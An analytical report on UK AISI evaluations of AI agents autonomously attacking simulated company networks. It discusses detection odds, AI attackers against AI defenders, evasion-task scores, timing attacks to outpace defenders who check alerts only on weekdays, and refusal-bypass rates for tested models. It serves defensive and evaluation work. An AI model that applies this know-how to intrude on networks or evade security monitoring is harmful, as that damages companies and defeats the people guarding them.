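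Another reason for caution is that AISI gave GPT-5.5 its initial access to the network. A criminal would have to get in first, and might fail or be caught. But a person could do this part without GPT-5.5, by deceiving an employee or buying a stolen login, and then hand over to the model. Phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to obtain logins or other access, affected 38 per cent of UK businesses in a year, according to a summary of the government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*. Such attempts are therefore routine, though the figure doesn't measure how many succeeded.

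A stronger objection is that the simulated network contains a route planted for the attacker. In a real company, one well-configured server could block the only path, so the success rate on The Last Ones cannot be used to estimate the success rate against real companies, even those whose networks nobody is monitoring.

However, an attacker who can choose among many companies needs only some of their networks to have a route that the model can find before the cost becomes too high. GPT-5.5's discoveries in real products show that it can find weaknesses nobody planted for it, but these were flaws in individual products, and finding one is different from finding a route through a company's network.

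## How much does the absence of active defences limit the result?

The missing defences matter most for companies that monitor their networks and respond quickly. In The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 could make any number of mistakes without anyone removing it from the network, and the few published tests of the model against simulated detection suggest that staying unnoticed was one of its weaker skills. But official surveys suggest that around half of British businesses do no security monitoring, so the range is closer to many real targets than it first appears.

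### What The Last Ones lacked

UK AISI and CAISI list three missing defences: active defenders, defensive tooling, and any penalty for actions that would trigger a security alert.

Active defenders look for intruders and act against them. A large company may employ a security team that works in shifts, while a smaller one may pay an outside firm to monitor its network.

Defensive tooling is software that helps people defend a network. Some of it collects records from many computers in one place, so that a person can see, for instance, that one account has logged in to a dozen machines within a minute. Endpoint detection software looks for unusual behaviour on individual computers. Some products can also respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a computer from the network.

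The Last Ones does not penalise a model for actions that security software would normally flag. Even without defenders, a test's designers could deduct points or end an attempt for such actions. In The Last Ones, a completed step counts the same whether it would have set off no alerts or hundreds.

### Active defences and hardening

Active defences detect and respond to an attack, while hardening reduces the number of weaknesses an attacker can use. At the estate agency, hardening would include installing updates and giving every computer a different administrator password. These measures work even when nobody is monitoring the network. An active defence would be a person or program that notices the reception computer trying to log in to the accounts department and disconnects it.

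A network can have either without the other:

| | Nobody is watching | Somebody is watching and responds |
|---|---|---|
| **Many weaknesses** | The intruder has many ways forward and plenty of time (The Last Ones) | The intruder has many ways forward but may not have time to use them |
| **Few weaknesses** | The intruder has plenty of time but few ways forward | The intruder has few ways forward and little time |

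AISI later tested models on a hardened network, Zero Energy, but hardening alone does not show what happens when somebody responds.

Defenders who spot an intruder often respond by changing passwords and closing connections, which also hardens the network. This makes it difficult to tell whether active defence or hardening stopped an attack.

### How detection changes an attack

In the range, a failed action uses up some of the model's tokens. In a monitored network, it also gives the defenders information. They may attribute a few wrong passwords to a forgetful employee, but several hundred in a minute would suggest an attack. GPT-5.5's persistence could therefore make it easier to detect.

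Reliability matters more when a network is monitored. In describing a test on web applications, OpenAI notes that a model that finds flaws consistently may be able to avoid detection systems that look for large numbers of attempts. If two models completed the attack in The Last Ones, one after ten failed actions and the other after a thousand, only the first might get through a monitored network.

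Detection also limits how long an attacker has. If security staff read their alerts only on weekday mornings, an intruder who starts on Friday night has until Monday morning. Working slowly might set off fewer alerts, but it gives the defenders longer to notice an attack that might otherwise finish before anyone responds.

Real defenders also have to avoid disrupting ordinary work. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared human operators with automated defenders on a simulated network, in some runs with simulated employees at work. The humans were the best at avoiding false alerts, which kept their overall costs low. A company can't disconnect a computer after every odd event without interrupting its staff, so it has to tolerate some unusual activity, and an intruder may be able to hide in it.

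GPT-5.5's completion of The Last Ones doesn't show whether it can attack without being detected. It had no reason to try, and a human expert who knew that nobody was monitoring the network would probably not have tried either.

### A worked example

Suppose that each of the 32 steps carries an independent 5 per cent chance, an invented figure, that defenders detect and remove the intruder. An attack that would otherwise succeed would then have about a 19 per cent chance of finishing (0.95 to the power of 32). About half of such attacks would end within the first 14 steps. About another three in ten would end later, when the intruder might already have copied data or taken over several computers.

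The table shows how much the answer depends on the invented figure. The last column assumes the model would complete 20 per cent of its attempts if nobody were watching, the rate GPT-5.5 achieved in AISI's April count.

| Chance of detection and removal at each step (invented) | Share of otherwise successful attacks that finish | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 72 per cent | 14 per cent |
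| 2 per cent | 52 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 19 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

Repeated attempts would also help less. If the success rate were 4 per cent instead of 20, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would fall from 67 to about 18 per cent, and it would be lower still if the company learned from the earlier attempts.

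The assumption of independence probably makes detection look more effective than it is. If a company's software misses an intruder's first ten steps, it may well be unable to detect that kind of activity. Suppose half of all companies have a 10 per cent chance of catching the intruder at each step and the other half have no chance. The average is still 5 per cent per step, but about 52 per cent of otherwise successful attacks would now finish, because the second group would never catch the intruder.

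Counting only the 32 steps, by contrast, understates the risk of detection, because an agent takes far more than 32 actions and failed actions can also raise alerts. In an attack with 500 actions, a chance of detection and removal of about 1 in 300 per action would have the same effect as 5 per cent per step. A defence that misses almost every suspicious action could therefore still stop most attacks that involve hundreds of them.

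### GPT-5.5 against simulated detection

GPT-5.5 passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 cyber scenarios, including one with simulated detection. That scenario temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many defences at once. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both failed it.

This is the most direct published evidence that GPT-5.5 could sometimes cope with a defence that reacts, but it is weak. A pass requires only one success in 16 attempts, so a model with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt would pass about 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI does not say how many attempts succeeded. The lockout is also milder than what a company could do, because a security team that finds an intruder can change the stolen passwords and close the route permanently.

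A separate scenario required the models to get past a firewall, which enforces fixed rules about which computers can communicate. This is closer to a test of hardening than of active defences. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed, but GPT-5.4, which is newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, did not, which suggests that chance may decide a single pass or fail.

OpenAI also published results from Irregular on isolated tasks in evasion, or getting past security measures. GPT-5.5's average success rate on these tasks was 54 per cent, compared with 98 per cent on simulated network attacks and 92 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws. It solved each evasion task at least once.

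The gap of around 40 percentage points could mean that GPT-5.5 was worse at evasion or that Irregular's evasion tasks were harder. Irregular's judgement that the model had limited operational security supports the first explanation.

The 54 per cent is not GPT-5.5's chance of getting through a defended network. A long attack may require the model to avoid detection many times, and one failure can end the attack. Some of Irregular's long scenarios include monitoring tools that react, but OpenAI's system card does not give separate results for those.

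### AI attackers against AI defenders

Other researchers have added defenders to simulated networks and compared the results with and without them. None of their published tests used GPT-5.5.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and AI agents as the defenders. Some defenders also ran on Opus 4.6, and others ran on alias2-mini, a smaller model from the security company Alias Robotics. The first two networks in the table contained flags for the attacker to find. On the other two, the researchers counted the computers that the attacker fully controlled.

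| Network | Defence | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| 6 computers | AI agent on one computer | 4 of 6 flags |
| 6 computers | AI agents covering every computer | 0 of 6 flags |
| 30 computers | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| 30 computers | AI agent on one computer | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| 30 computers | AI agents covering every computer | 0 of 30 flags |
| Company, about 20 computers | None | 11 computers in about 4 hours |
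| Company, about 20 computers | Opus 4.6 | 6 computers in about 12 hours |
| Company, about 20 computers | alias2-mini | 11 computers in under 5 hours |
| Military exercise, about 15 computers | None | 16 computers in about 48 hours over five sessions |
| Military exercise, about 15 computers | Opus 4.6 | 0 computers |
| Military exercise, about 15 computers | alias2-mini | 0 computers |

According to the paper's summary, defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 per cent. That range excludes the weakest defences. With a defending agent on only one computer, the attacker still captured 60 to 70 per cent of the flags.

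The results on the first two networks are mainly evidence for hardening, because the agents needed between three and 15 minutes to lock down the computers, and the attacker had taken at least 22 minutes to capture its first flag when there was no defence. On the larger network, the agents blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. This kept the attacker out, but a real company that did the same would also keep out its staff and customers.

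A fairer contest requires the defenders to keep services running. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) imposed this condition in competitions where AI agents attacked and defended at the same time, and found no statistically significant difference between their performance in attack and in defence.

The company network results show that detection is useful only if an effective response follows. The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while the Opus 4.6 defender took about two hours. But alias2-mini did not change the network's passwords, and after four hours it accidentally locked itself out. The attacker ended up controlling as many computers as it had with no defender. Opus 4.6 changed the passwords and tripled the time the attack took, but it still lost control of the network because it had left its own monitoring system poorly protected.

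On the military network, the attack scored zero against both defenders, but for different reasons. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker within 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later, so active defence made a difference. The alias2-mini defender put its protective rules on the wrong machine, and the attack failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

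These comparisons come from one defended run per combination. The defenders also had a 30-minute head start on the company and military networks, along with full knowledge of the systems and administrators' passwords.

### Twenty more contests

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) describe a larger experiment on the same two networks. They had Opus 4.6 imitate five state-backed hacking groups and ran each version against both AI defenders on both networks, for 20 runs in all. They report that the attacker compromised the company network in all ten runs there, and that all ten runs on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

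In one of the ten company runs, the attacker controlled only two computers and the defender kept it at the edge of the network. The study defines a compromise as control of the network's central accounts or of at least three computers, so this run does not clearly qualify. The general pattern would be the same if only the other nine runs counted.

Better defenders reduced the damage on the company network. The attacker took over an average of 4.6 computers against Opus 4.6, compared with 9.8 against alias2-mini. But even Opus 4.6 usually failed to stop the attack, and in one run it never noticed an attacker that gained control of the whole network in 84 minutes. In eight of the ten runs, the attacker used the defenders' own management software against them, so defensive software can become another weakness if a company does not secure it.

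The attackers were often noisy. Defenders usually noticed them because they scanned the network or repeatedly failed to log in. None of the attackers used traditional methods of concealment, although some were imitating groups known for stealth. Detection still took from eight minutes to over two hours, and the defender never detected the attacker in three runs, including one in which the attacker guessed passwords more than 80,000 times.

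Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout decided the outcome, rather than the attacker's profile or the defender's model. Two networks are too few to establish this. The military network had stricter internal divisions, but the company network also had factory-set passwords that helped the attacker, so its weak hardening could explain much of the difference. Balassone and colleagues also misstate the earlier result, writing that defenders reduced the attacker's success "by 0–55%" when the original paper reports a reduction to 0–55%.

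Both papers come largely from Alias Robotics, which develops AI security agents, with co-authors from the firm that supplied the company and military networks. Both firms have a commercial interest in this kind of test, but the researchers report many failures, so they are less likely to have simply selected flattering results.

These results are hard to apply to GPT-5.5. It got further than Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, so it might also do better against the same defenders, but a company could also use GPT-5.5 to defend itself. The experiments are better evidence that the effect of active defences varies greatly. On one network a defender stopped the attack, while on another a defender running on the same model usually only slowed it down.

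### What monitoring software noticed at AISI

AISI has some evidence from a test with detection systems in place. It used AI models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud computing system, which had the same detection systems as the version its researchers use. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a basic commercial alerting product did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced product correctly identified some of the agent's aggressive behaviour as unusual, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

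This exercise was meant to find weaknesses, and defenders did not try to stop the agent. It still shows that a company can pay for monitoring and get no warning. The invented 5 per cent in the worked example could be close to zero with one product and much higher with another.

Tests on real networks do not necessarily measure an AI agent's ability to escape notice either. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested AI agents and ten human testers on a university network of about 8,000 computers. The best agent found nine valid weaknesses and came second overall. That is good evidence that AI agents can find flaws in a large working network, but finding flaws is a different task from escaping notice.

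### How many companies are watching?

How much the absence of active defences limits AISI's result depends on the size of the company being attacked. The objection that success on an undefended range is weak evidence about real attacks is partly right, because real companies have security software and people who respond to it. The usual reply, that many companies barely monitor their networks, is also partly right.

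Official UK figures on security monitoring come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the Home Office and DSIT, the government department to which AISI belongs. The survey covers 2,112 businesses and was published on 30 April 2026, the same day as AISI's report on GPT-5.5. In the year before the survey, 32 per cent of businesses had used security monitoring tools, 33 per cent had monitored what their users did, and 48 per cent had done at least one of the two.

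INE, Spain's national statistics office, asks a more relevant question: whether a company has a monitoring system that can detect suspicious activity. The table compares Spain and the UK by company size. A dash means the UK survey's main comparison gives no figure for that size.

| Employees | Spain: system that detects suspicious activity | UK: security monitoring tools or user monitoring | UK: formal plan for responding to incidents |
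|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 | 34 per cent | – | – |
| 50 to 249 | 57 per cent | 80 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 250 or more | 82 per cent | 91 per cent | 76 per cent |
| All businesses surveyed | 39 per cent | 48 per cent | 25 per cent |

The overall UK and Spanish figures are not directly comparable, because only the UK survey includes businesses with fewer than ten employees. The UK measure is also broader, since a business that checks which websites its staff visit might count as monitoring user activity even if it can't spot an intruder.

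In the UK, 52 per cent of businesses have neither kind of monitoring, but that figure is a slightly misleading guide to networks like The Last Ones. Most British businesses have fewer than ten employees, and many of those have only a few laptops and some online services, so an attacker would have no network of 20 computers to cross. Companies with 10 to 249 employees are a better match. In Spain, between 43 and 66 per cent of them, depending on size, have no system that detects suspicious activity.

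Having a security tool also doesn't mean that anyone responds to its alerts. Only a quarter of UK businesses have a formal incident response plan, though this figure may understate how prepared they are, since a small firm can phone its IT supplier without a written plan. DSIT and the Home Office found that 64 per cent of small businesses and 70 per cent of medium-sized ones had an external cyber security provider, and some of these providers monitor for attacks outside working hours.

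Most real companies have some protection that The Last Ones lacks. In the UK survey, 81 per cent of businesses reported up-to-date malware protection, which looks for harmful programs and can block them automatically. It might stop some attacks, but it is less useful against an intruder who logs in with a real password and uses the company's own software. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.6 took over the undefended company network without exploiting any software flaws.

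The objection is therefore strongest for large organisations, since nine in ten of those in the UK do some monitoring. They include many of the companies where an attack could do the most damage, and completing The Last Ones is poor evidence that GPT-5.5 could take over their networks. The result is more informative about smaller companies with unmonitored office networks, although those networks would still need to have a chain of weaknesses for the model to find.

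### The case for testing with defenders

RAND, an American research organisation, has called for tests that include active defenders. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave Anthropic's coding agent a set of security challenges. Almost everyone who had tried the harder ones with help from 2025 chatbots had failed. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers concluded that such exercises, and ranges of passive, vulnerable computers, would soon be too easy to measure progress.

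They also argue that testing only attacks leaves out how AI helps defenders. A model that makes attackers twice as effective might change little if it did the same for security teams, but a range without defenders would measure only the effect on attackers.

Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with defenders are much more complicated and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. That effect can be large, as the difference between 4.6 and 9.8 captured computers in Balassone and colleagues' experiment shows. A laboratory that wanted a low score for its model could choose excellent defenders, so a useful test would have to use the same defenders for every model and describe them clearly.

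AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. It could isolate the effect of these defences by running the same model on The Last Ones with and without them. Ten attempts in each condition would not be enough. If defenders reduced the success rate from 20 to 4 per cent, AISI would need roughly 65 to 75 attempts in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It could probably detect a difference with fewer attempts by recording how many steps the model completed before the defenders removed it.

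## What happened when the institute tested models on a hardened network?

Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardened company network, in every run they finished (12 and 11 runs, respectively). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026, seven months after its report on GPT-5.5. The best models evidently no longer need a weak network with a planted route. But the test had no defenders to respond to the attacks, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

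### A fictional research company

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It is the hardest of several ranges AISI has built since April in consultation with the NCSC, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The Jakarta Post reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it.

The network has separate parts for office work, administration and research. Help Net Security reports that each part has its own Active Directory forest, a self-contained installation of Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on a company's Windows computers. Control of one forest does not automatically give control of another, so an intruder who took over the office part would still have to break into the research part.

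The hardened network also uses single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for several services and leaves fewer passwords to reuse. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated computer, so a mistake on an everyday laptop is less likely to expose their accounts. The computers sign or encrypt the traffic between them, which makes it harder to forge or read. They also run endpoint protection, which can block harmful programs.

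Most of these measures are hardening. Endpoint protection is a limited active defence as well, because it can react during an attack.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Small and hardened |
| Planted route | Yes | No |
| Configuration | Deliberate weaknesses | Follows many recommended practices |
| Starting position | Connected to the network, no credentials | No credentials, but more internal access than AISI intended |
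| Final objective | Takeover of the whole network | Administrative control of the research part's Windows computers |
| Automated protection | None | Endpoint protection |
| People or AI responding to the attack | None | None |
| First completion reported | April 2026 | December 2026 |

Some coverage confuses the two ranges. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes Zero Energy as a "small, weakly defended company network", but AISI used those words for The Last Ones.

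Without a planted route, a model's failure could mean that the network had no way through. After two models succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were easier to interpret, because at least one route evidently existed.

### Results on Zero Energy

The table gives the median of each model's successful runs, so half took less and half took more. A dash means that the figure does not apply or that news reports of the test do not include it.

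| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median tokens | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | 73.1 million | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | – | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

One further GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to Mathur. Counting it as a failure would make the result 11 of 12.

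GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Many headlines gave the model's time as about five hours, but a typical run took almost three times as long. A typical run still used fewer tokens than the 100 million that AISI allowed GPT-5.5 for each attempt on The Last Ones.

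GPT-6.2 Astra was more reliable on the hardened network than GPT-5.5 was on the weak one, The Last Ones. Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 74 to 100 per cent for its underlying success rate. GPT-5.5's highest count on The Last Ones was three successes in ten runs, and the same kind of interval puts its rate at 65 per cent at most.

News reports do not give the number of attempts GPT-5.6 Sol made, but the number hardly affects the comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if Sol had failed only twice, such a contrast would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test.

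GPT-5.5 has no published result on Zero Energy and is not among the three tested models named in AISI's announcement. Infosecurity Magazine concludes that the two Astra models are far better than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, but this comparison uses scores from different ranges. AISI's announcement gives no Zero Energy result for Claude Mythos Preview either.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget. The models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI designed the range and had been testing these companies' models all year, so its mistake is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of how long a hardened network will withstand attack.

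The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-5.5 could have completed The Last Ones largely by recognising familiar kinds of weakness and persisting, but Zero Energy had no such weaknesses planted in it.

### The planted route and the weak configuration

Zero Energy removed AISI's guarantee of a route through The Last Ones and most of that network's bad configuration, which are two common reasons for doubting GPT-5.5's result. Two models still succeeded every time, so an AI model can find its own way through at least one well-configured network.

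GPT-5.6 Sol's failures make the doubts about GPT-5.5 look more reasonable, though they don't settle them. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average on The Last Ones in July but never solved Zero Energy. A model can evidently do very well on the first range without being able to attack a hardened network, so AISI was right to limit its conclusion about GPT-5.5 to small networks with weak security.

It is unclear what stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, because AISI removed the planted route, strengthened the controls and added endpoint protection at the same time. AISI could separate these causes by running the same model on two more networks, one hardened but with a planted route and the other weak but without one.

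### The missing security team

Zero Energy had no security operations centre, the team that watches a company's network for intruders. Endpoint protection could block an action, but no person or AI system was there to read its alerts, change a stolen password or disconnect a computer. The test therefore does not resolve the main doubt about active defences.

Results from Irregular suggest that this doubt still matters for the newer models. On isolated evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, close to the 54 per cent OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.5. But GPT-6 Astra reached 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. If the evasion tasks stayed comparable, models became much better at attacking but no better at getting past security measures.

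The length of the attacks would also help a company that was watching for them. In Balassone and colleagues' experiment, AI defenders that noticed an intruder usually did so within a couple of hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours. But if a company's staff read alerts only on weekday mornings, a median run that started at 6 p.m. on Friday would finish before they saw any. GPT-6.2 Astra would finish before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday, and GPT-6 Astra early on Sunday afternoon.

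### Conditions that made the attack easier

AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI replied that it had released the model with stricter protections against high-risk requests and required extra vetting for wider access, TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

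The difference between the tested and public versions could be large. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in the company's tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past Astra's refusals, though OpenAI also uses separate software to detect misuse.

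The setup error more seriously weakens the claim that the models broke into a hardened network. AISI intended the models to get through outward-facing computers before reaching the protected systems inside, but a configuration mistake let them skip that stage. They still had no login credentials. AISI calls this starting point "assumed compromise", meaning the test began as if an intruder had already gained a foothold.

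This makes Zero Energy more like The Last Ones, which also gives the model its initial access. The success was still not trivial. The mistake was in the range, so GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage, and it failed. But the results provide little evidence of how well the outer layer would have resisted an attack.

AISI also switched off Windows protections that isolate sensitive data, such as login secrets, from the rest of the computer. These protections use virtual machine technology and did not work well inside the virtual machines that made up the range. A real company could have them running, and nobody has published a test of how often the models succeed against the same network with them on.

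The computers had only security updates from before September 2026, so they were missing at least two months of fixes when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that installs updates within hours would have been better protected, although many companies take longer.

The objective was also narrow. A model succeeded if it obtained the login secret of one administrator account in the research part of the network. It did not have to find valuable documents, copy them out, stay hidden for weeks or damage anything. An intruder with that account could probably attempt all of these, but each attempt would give defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

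Finally, the network was small and had no real employees, accumulated old systems or cloud services. AISI acknowledges that a network entirely on a company's own premises is now unusual. It is unclear whether these differences made the attack easier or harder, because old systems and careless employees create openings, while a cloud provider may add protections.

### Conditions that held the models back

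AISI ran all the tests without internet access, so the models could not look anything up or download new tools. In its post, as quoted by The Jakarta Post, AISI wrote that the findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". It said that the models might do better with an improved scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering them. AISI also did not test how useful the models would be to a person carrying out an attack.

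That description is fair for the models' ability on this network, but it would be misleading as a minimum for attacks on companies in general, because the setup error and the lack of defenders made the attack easier. AISI notes that a real attacker would still have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace a security team.

AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network in the next version of Zero Energy. It will also test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which should show how much the accidental access mattered. The published results so far cover only OpenAI's models, but AISI expects to test models from other companies.

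### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability on 1 September, three months before AISI published these results. It was the first model to receive the company's highest rating, one level above GPT-5.5's.

OpenAI based the decision on automated tests and on work by security experts. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of known browser flaws. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the second test, where it also used two previously unknown flaws.

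In the expert-led work, GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. GPT-5.5 had never produced a complete working exploit on its own in OpenAI's comparable tests. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and planned to limit the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

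This evidence mainly concerns building exploits, which is one way to reach Critical. Zero Energy comes closer to testing the other way, a novel attack on a hardened target. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI concluded its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. That support is limited because some of the hardening was missing or did not work as planned.

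Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra after testing it on FrontierCyber, the company's set of challenges on real products. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several serious new flaws. But Irregular wrote that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
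|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Medium | 15 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Hard | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Elite | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |

Irregular assigned these levels by predicting how difficult each challenge would be. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the predictions are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. The lack of any success at the elite level is still good evidence of a limit.

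Irregular's finding need not contradict AISI's, because AISI tested the model on a simulated company network, while Irregular tested it on individual products whose makers have spent years removing flaws. A company can follow good practice throughout its network and still leave a combination of settings that an intruder can use. Irregular's results are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. One of Irregular's successes was against part of a browser with a main layer of protection switched off, while OpenAI reports that the model got through that kind of layer in its own tests. The two companies may have used different browsers, or OpenAI's experts may have used the model more effectively.

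### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

Peter Haigh's NCSC blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) came out alongside AISI's results. Haigh wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help.

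His second judgement does not depend on Zero Energy being a typical company. The NCSC sees the security practices of many British organisations, and Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But he did not estimate how many companies are vulnerable, and the test provides no basis for doing so.

Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, because AISI has found that they lag the best models by four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in mid-November 2026, so that lag would end between mid-March and mid-May 2027. Estimates of the lag are rough, but the forecast would hold even if the lag were a full year. People who have a model's weights can often remove its refusals, so once open-weight models reach this level, a test with safeguards off would be a better guide to what attackers can use.

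The NCSC advises organisations to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Its practical advice, as summarised by Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine, covers both hardening and active defence:

- Disconnect systems that do not need the internet, and keep a record of the rest and who owns them.
- Fix vulnerabilities within hours, and take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them.
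- Protect administrators' accounts, and use passkeys (a replacement for passwords that is harder to steal) where possible.
- Monitor continuously for intruders, and be ready to isolate affected systems while essential services keep running.
- Keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an attack.

Haigh said that none of this is new, but that it has become more urgent. He put most weight on reducing the openings available to an attacker. Two models defeated the hardened network, but it kept out GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of the summer, so hardening can still stop a capable attacker. Monitoring gives a company a chance against the models that get through. Small businesses may manage the passkeys and backups themselves, but most would have to pay an outside provider for continuous monitoring and repairs within hours.
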